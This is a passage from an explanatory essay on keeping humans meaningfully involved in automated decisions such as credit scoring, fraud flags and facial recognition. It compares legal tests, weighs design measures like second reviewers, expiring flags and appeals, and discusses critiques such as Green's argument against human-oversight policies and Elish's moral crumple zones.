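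| EU, SCHUFA: does the lender draw strongly on the score? | Yes | Unclear | Probably not | Yes |
| UK: is meaningful human involvement missing? | Probably yes | No | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act: is a benefits authority's score high-risk? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, from December 2027 |
| US federal agencies: is the output a principal basis? | Very likely | Arguable | Probably not | Yes |
| California: does the score substantially replace the person? | Yes | No | No | Rules adopted, duties from January 2027 |
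| Colorado's 2024 Act: is the score a substantial factor? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Postponed in 2025 to June 2026, with revisions under debate |
| US credit reporting: did the report contribute to the refusal? | Yes | Yes, if it contributed | Yes, if it contributed | Yes |

All seven tests would probably treat the score as the decision when the clerk is hurried. They give different results for the careful clerk because some depend on the score's role and others on the person's work. A test based on the person's work gives lenders a sensible incentive to hire careful clerks, but it leaves an applicant with fewer rights to an explanation when the clerk has made an honest mistake. A test based on the score's role protects that applicant, but it gives lenders less reason to pay for better review because doing so wouldn't exempt them from the rules.

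Withholding the flag at random, as in the audits described earlier, could settle some of the doubtful cases by showing whether the careful clerk relies on the score or on the phone calls and documents. So far, these laws and judgments don't require such a test, and an applicant like the nurse can't run one herself.

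## Which designs keep the decision with a person, and when is that worth it?

A law can require human involvement, but how well people catch mistakes depends on how the organisation designs their work. Eight measures address the failures described so far, though researchers have tested only some of them in experiments.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority and time to disagree | Reviewers can only confirm flags | People corrected fewer errors when correcting took extra work | More staff, and more wrong overrides if reviewers judge badly |
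| Evidence the detector did not use | Reviewers repeat the detector's mistake | Allegheny's call workers used family records to catch some faulty scores | Slower and more intrusive checks |
| A second independent reviewer | One person's mistake settles the case | Mixed | Extra staff, and more missed dangers |
| Flags that expire | People act on an old flag | Incidents only | A real danger can lapse unread |
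| Cancellations that reach everyone | People act on a flag that a reviewer has rejected | Kenwood | Shared systems, and wrong cancellations also spread |
| Recorded reasons | Nobody can tell a decision from a confirmation | Indirect | Time, and a push towards agreement if only overrides need a reason |
| Appeal to a different person | Reviewers defend their own mistakes | Mostly incidents | Staff, and relief that may come too late |
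| A named owner of the threshold | Nobody answers for the balance of errors | Incidents only | Slower changes, and a possible scapegoat |

### Giving reviewers grounds to disagree

Reviewers have real authority when rejecting a flag takes no more effort than confirming it. If a bank requires a manager's signature before an analyst releases a flagged transfer, it should also require one before the analyst refuses it. The bank should base staffing on how long the evidence takes to read. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly instead of examining them.

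Giving reviewers authority over the decision can make results worse unless they also have evidence that the detector didn't use. An organisation can list the data its detector receives and give reviewers at least one useful source that isn't on the list, such as a phone call or a physical examination.

Kandikatla and Radeljić cite research suggesting that doctors engage more critically with AI output when patients take part in the reasoning, for example about a possible melanoma. They add that patients contribute more by changing how doctors think than by supplying knowledge, so involving them can't replace systematic checks.

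Gathering new evidence also burdens the person flagged. When a bank phones a customer about a transfer, it asks for private information, and if the customer is a fraudster, the call warns them that the bank is suspicious.

### When does a second reviewer help?

Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of false flags, so the organisation acts against 300 of every 1,000 harmless people it flags. The organisation then adds a second reviewer who also misses 30%, and it acts only if both uphold the flag. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the false flags, so the number falls from 300 to 90.

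Now suppose the second reviewer can see the first one's conclusion and follows the first one's mistakes 80% of the time. Together they miss 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, and the organisation acts against 240 people. The general formula is:

share missed by both = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The second reviewer has to examine only the flags that the first upheld. If the first reviewer upholds 180 of 200 true flags, along with 300 false ones, the second has 480 cases to examine. An independent second reviewer would prevent 210 wrongful actions, or one for every 2.3 reviews. A reviewer who tends to follow the first would prevent 60, or one for every eight reviews.

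Requiring agreement also lets more dangers through. If the independent reviewer wrongly dismisses 10% of true flags, the system misses another 18 dangerous cases. Where missing a danger would cause serious harm, a disagreement should lead to further enquiry instead of automatic dismissal.

The 9% figure is optimistic, because a blurred photograph that misleads one careful person will often mislead another. An organisation can get closer to it by hiding the first reviewer's conclusion from the second and giving them different evidence. At a bank, one analyst could study the account while another calls the customer. The bank could then give both analysts the same planted false flags and check how often both fail to recognise the same flag as false.

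Experience with second reviewers is mixed. In Skitka's flight simulator, a second person watching the instruments made no significant difference. The MASAI breast-screening trial used one radiologist with AI support for most scans and found no clear rise in missed cancers. A second person can also make the first feel less responsible. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk in a hiring system with two designated overseers and concluded that the two needed more clearly defined roles.

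### Expiry dates and cancellations

A flag describes a case at one moment, but people may act on it much later. An organisation can give each flag an expiry time, after which people must check the case again before using the flag. A camera alert about a gun might expire after ten minutes unless somebody renews it, while a facial recognition lead might last a month.

When a flag expires, permission to act on it should end, but the record should remain so that a company that changes its rule, as OpenAI did, can reassess old cases. The organisation also needs to count flags that expire unread, because an overloaded team could otherwise clear its backlog by waiting.

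A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert, including people it was forwarded to. At Kenwood High School, the principal overlooked a cancellation sent as a separate text message. A safer alert would link to a live status page that shows "cancelled" above the image after a cancellation. Police dispatchers could check the same page.

This design requires schools and police to connect their systems and keep them working. Because a reviewer may cancel a true alert by mistake, the page should also show who cancelled it and why. No trial has yet shown how many mistaken responses the design would prevent, but an organisation can test it cheaply by cancelling a practice alert and asking each recipient for its status.

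### Reasons, appeals and threshold owners

Reviewers should record their reasons for confirming flags as well as for rejecting them, so that agreeing isn't the easier choice. Those reasons should be kept in the case file, so that a judge who reads "credible source" in a warrant application can learn that the source was software.

Appeals need a different reviewer because the original one has a reason to defend the decision. They also depend on people learning of the decision in time. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a Michigan system that searched for fraud in unemployment benefit claims. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often didn't check. If they didn't reply, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were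 wrong.

MIDAS gave people a chance to respond, but many could easily have missed it. An organisation should confirm that someone has received a notice before treating their silence as an answer.

A named person should own the threshold, with the power to change it and a duty to explain each change. That person needs regular figures on false flags, successful appeals and dangers found in random checks of unflagged cases. When British police forces complained about losing leads, for example, an owner would also have had to report how many innocent people the system had wrongly flagged at the old setting. The owner also needs the power to lower the workload or suspend the detector, since otherwise they would be blamed for problems they couldn't fix.

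### What have recent oversight frameworks tested?

Several frameworks for organising this work appeared in 2025 and 2026. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs, such as a wrong report on a patient. Systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases and can retrain or redesign the detector. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. The organisation fills in a template stating who does each job, what information they receive, when they must act and how they record their reasons.

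The researchers applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them find unclear responsibilities, such as those of the two hiring overseers. This shows that people can use the template to examine a system, but the researchers didn't measure whether using it led to fewer harmful decisions.

Kandikatla and Radeljić match the type of oversight to the level of risk. When the risk is medium or high, a person approves individual outputs. When the risk is low, a person monitors the system and handles exceptions. They illustrate the method with examples from published work on loans, student performance and patient scheduling. Risk is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't determine whether a reviewer can improve the decision. In a high-risk case, there may be no time for review, or the reviewer may have nothing to add.

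In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Each had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on those answers, or to look closely at borderline grades.

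The participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other overseers. They then built paper models of a better interface. Faas and colleagues combined the participants' ideas with research on job satisfaction to produce twelve design considerations. The workshops are good evidence of what makes this kind of work tedious, but paper models can't show whether the considerations would help people catch more errors.

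Experiments support having people judge a case before they see the flag, but most of the other proposals still lack such evidence, so an organisation should try them on a small scale first.

### Green's argument against human-oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that adding a person can make a bad system harder to challenge. Ben Green, who also ran the pretrial experiments with Yiling Chen, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. His argument has four premises:

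1. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made solely by software, fourteen emphasise a person's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.
2. People usually can't do what the policies expect. They follow wrong advice, overrule good advice and add biases of their own. Police using live facial recognition in London, for instance, judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were.
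3. The promise of oversight makes officials and the public more willing to accept flawed tools.
4. When a tool causes harm, its vendor and the agency's leaders can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

Green concludes that these policies leave the original harms in place while weakening pressure to fix or abandon the tools.

*State v. Loomis*, a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court, illustrates the third premise. The court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as the scores didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it raises the concerns the court meant to settle. The court could reply that a score may properly change a sentence as one factor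 among several, but this reply would require evidence that judges can give the score the right weight.

The second premise is strongest when reviewers have no more information than the detector. It is weaker in cases such as Allegheny County, which Green acknowledges as an exception, and the later trials in Dane County and Colorado are further exceptions. The evidence therefore supports testing each arrangement rather than assuming that oversight generally fails.

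The third premise has less direct evidence. In Green's examples, officials defend their tools by citing human review, but the examples don't show that they would have dropped the tools without it. The concern is still reasonable. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that "human in the loop" is so vague that it is practically meaningless, yet AI-generated search summaries on the subject are dominated by claims that it guarantees oversight.

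### Proving that oversight works first

Green would require government agencies to justify an algorithm before using it. An agency would first rule out uses that violate basic rights, no matter how accurate the tool is. It would then consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and whether the tool is trustworthy enough for the stakes.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
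|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

The grid works better for single steps than for whole systems. For example, comparing a DNA order with known pathogens needs little discretion, so software can do it, but judging whether a customer has a good reason to order a dangerous sequence needs much more.

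If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public first, because they are quick and cheap, then experiments with the professionals who would use the tool. The agency would publish its evidence and need approval from the public or an elected body. A similar procedure in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the tool.

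None of the policies Green surveyed required testing people and the algorithm together before use. Such a test would be an improvement, but dangerous cases are usually much rarer in real work than in a laboratory, so laboratory results may not hold in practice. A trial that starts with a small share of live cases would help, provided that the organisation protects the people affected.

Green also considers an algorithm trustworthy only if outsiders can examine its code, training data and development. For a detector of weapons or fraud, an independent inspector might have to examine these confidentially, and the public would then have to trust the inspector.

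Demanding proof can delay a good detector, which leaves dangers undetected. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still make other reforms. That argument is more convincing for bail decisions than for a bank facing a new kind of fraud that its staff can't find by hand.

### Who takes the blame?

The fourth premise draws on a concept from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

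Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The plane stalled, and one pilot raised its nose when he should have lowered it. The controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. At one point the stall warning stopped because the plane's angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading. When a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning started again.

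American news coverage focused on the pilots' errors, which were fatal, but Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice over and had begun replacing them on other planes. Elish also points out that regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

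The same thing can happen when a reviewer confirms a wrong flag. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that facial recognition hadn't failed. Green notes that the chief had himself admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective deserved some of the blame for not looking for better evidence, but the chief and the vendors were responsible for putting such an unreliable tool into use.

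Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses. Its screen showed that it hadn't delivered the dose, so technicians gave it again. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had traced the fault to the software, and the press blamed the machine. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones are more likely to form just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has worked out the causes. An organisation should therefore publish what its reviewers could see and do before it judges their conduct.

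*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) reaches a similar view by classifying the ways such systems fail. It finds that many failures are beyond the human's control and calls for laws that assign responsibility accordingly.

### What is the person there to do?

Crootof and colleagues, who are law professors, argue that policymakers often require human involvement without deciding what the person should do. They identify nine roles that person could have, and a bank's fraud analyst could fill any of them.

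| Job | What the analyst does | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting | Finds and reverses wrong flags | Other evidence and the power to release transfers |
| Providing resilience | Takes over if the detector fails | Practice at working without it |
| Justifying | Explains a refusal to the customer | An understanding of the detector's reasons |
| Protecting dignity | Treats the customer as more than a record | Time to listen |
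| Being accountable | Answers for the outcome | Real control over it |
| Standing in | Shows that the bank has done something | Only to be present |
| Adding friction | Slows the system down | A step that software can't skip |
| Keeping a job | Remains employed | Only to be present |
| Acting as an interface | Passes information between customer and software | Clear information from both |

Analysts need the power to reverse refusals if their job is to correct errors, but not if they only explain the refusals. Problems arise when the job an organisation advertises doesn't match the one it has designed. For example, a bank may promise that its analysts catch mistakes but give them only enough time and authority to explain refusals.

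Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state what job the person in the system is meant to do, or to make the system's designers state it. Regulators could reward an honest description with lighter scrutiny and penalise a false one. Auditors would then know what to measure. If an analyst's job is to correct errors, for example, they could count how many wrong flags the analyst reversed.

Professions have an interest in presenting rules that protect their jobs as rules that catch errors. The Social Science Research Council reports that bills requiring a human in the loop have continued to spread in 2026 and that unions see them as vital protection against job losses. Washington State, for example, passed a law requiring physicians to review some uses of algorithms. Protecting doctors' jobs may be a worthwhile aim, but it won't necessarily make patients safer. If a law has both aims, lawmakers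 should measure its effect on each separately.

### When should software decide alone?

Full automation is easy to justify when reviewers add more errors than they remove. Suppose a detector raises 1,000 flags and 950 are correct. If reviewers release 30 of the 50 harmless cases but also 38 dangerous ones, the number of errors rises from 50 to 58.

| | Harmless cases acted on | Dangerous cases released | Total errors |
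|---|---|---|---|
| Software acts on every flag | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Reviewers decide | 20 | 38 | 58 |

If acting against a harmless person and releasing a dangerous case are equally harmful, the organisation should let the software decide. If acting against a harmless person is ten times as bad, full automation causes 500 units of harm and human review causes 238. If releasing a dangerous case is ten times as bad, automation causes 50 units and review causes 400. Ignoring staff costs, review is worthwhile here only if acting against a harmless person does at least 1.3 times as much harm as releasing a dangerous case.

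*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why this may happen more often as AI improves. People tend to treat the AI's advice as new evidence even when it rests on facts they have already considered. If an analyst is suspicious because a customer has moved house three times, and the detector gives a high score for the same reason, the analyst may count the moves twice.

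In this model, once AI is accurate enough, it does better alone than with a person who makes this mistake. If the person and the AI rely on largely the same information, the AI only has to be more accurate than the person, but the less information they share, the more accurate it has to be. A person who allowed perfectly for the overlap would always improve the result. The model therefore supports automating the decision when reviewers read the same file as the detector, but it also supports giving reviewers different evidence.

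Even accurate automation can be a poor choice if circumstances change. Crootof and colleagues point out that algorithms can fail when a case differs slightly from those they were built for. For example, a medical tool designed on the assumption that patients can have blood transfusions may fail when a patient refuses them on religious grounds. A hospital needs a way to find such exceptions, even if doctors no longer check every output.

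MIDAS, Michigan's fraud detection system, shows what can happen when an organisation automates decisions with a bad detector. The error rate was 93% without a human reviewer and 44% with one. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, so the reviewers may not account for the whole difference. Michigan settled a lawsuit by agreeing to involve a person in every fraud finding, but with a 44% error rate even after human review, it also needed a much better way of detecting fraud.

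### Accountability, dignity and the power to contest

The threshold's owner, the vendor and the organisation's leaders can all answer for an automatic decision, despite the objection that full automation would leave nobody to answer for its mistakes. They also have more control over the decision than a hurried reviewer does. Accountability therefore requires responsible people with real power, but they needn't review each case.

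The strong form of the argument from dignity holds that a machine making an important decision about someone treats them as a bundle of data, and that only a human decision shows proper respect. This would justify keeping a judge in charge of sentencing even if software predicted reoffending better. The argument has little force for a system that shoots down missiles. It also gives little support for using a reviewer who spends twenty seconds on a file, since that person hardly considers the individual either.

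Crootof and colleagues find the weaker form more persuasive, in which a human protects dignity by doing something useful, such as listening to an explanation or considering unusual circumstances. They cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate when AI was more involved, though the source of the data mattered far more. But feelings of legitimacy are an unreliable guide, because a friendly official with no power can make an unfair decision easier to accept.

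Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that debates about oversight focus too much on the professional using the AI. For Ji, the central question is whether the affected person can "understand, question, and reshape" the decision. The nurse whom a lender refused for moving house three times might learn that a stable address would lower her score. That would tell her how to avoid being flagged, but she might want to argue that moving house shouldn't count as a sign of fraud. To do that, she would need to reach someone who can change the rule, as well as someone who can reconsider her case.

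This view can justify spending staff time on appeals instead of routine review. Suppose a lender has 50 staff hours for 1,000 flagged applicants, 100 of whom are honest and were flagged by mistake. It could spend three minutes on every case and correct 20 of the 100 mistakes. Or it could refuse all 1,000 automatically and spend half an hour on each appeal. If 50 honest and 50 dishonest applicants appealed, and staff recognised 90% of the honest ones, the lender would correct 45 mistakes. If only 10 honest applicants appealed, it would correct nine. In this example, appeals correct more mistakes than routine review only if more than about 22% of honest applicants appeal.

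Many people won't appeal, because they don't know they can or don't have the time. Green objects that a right to human review after an automatic decision puts the burden of seeking it on people the system has already harmed. Ji also stresses that disadvantaged people are the least able to cope with being misdirected. The lender could reduce the burden by sending a clear notice, accepting appeals by phone and reviewing some refusals at random.

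In some safety work, people also can't contest a flag before anyone acts on it. Police can't warn a suspected attacker and wait for a reply, and an appeal can't undo a wrongful shooting. A bank may not be allowed to reveal a suspicious activity report.
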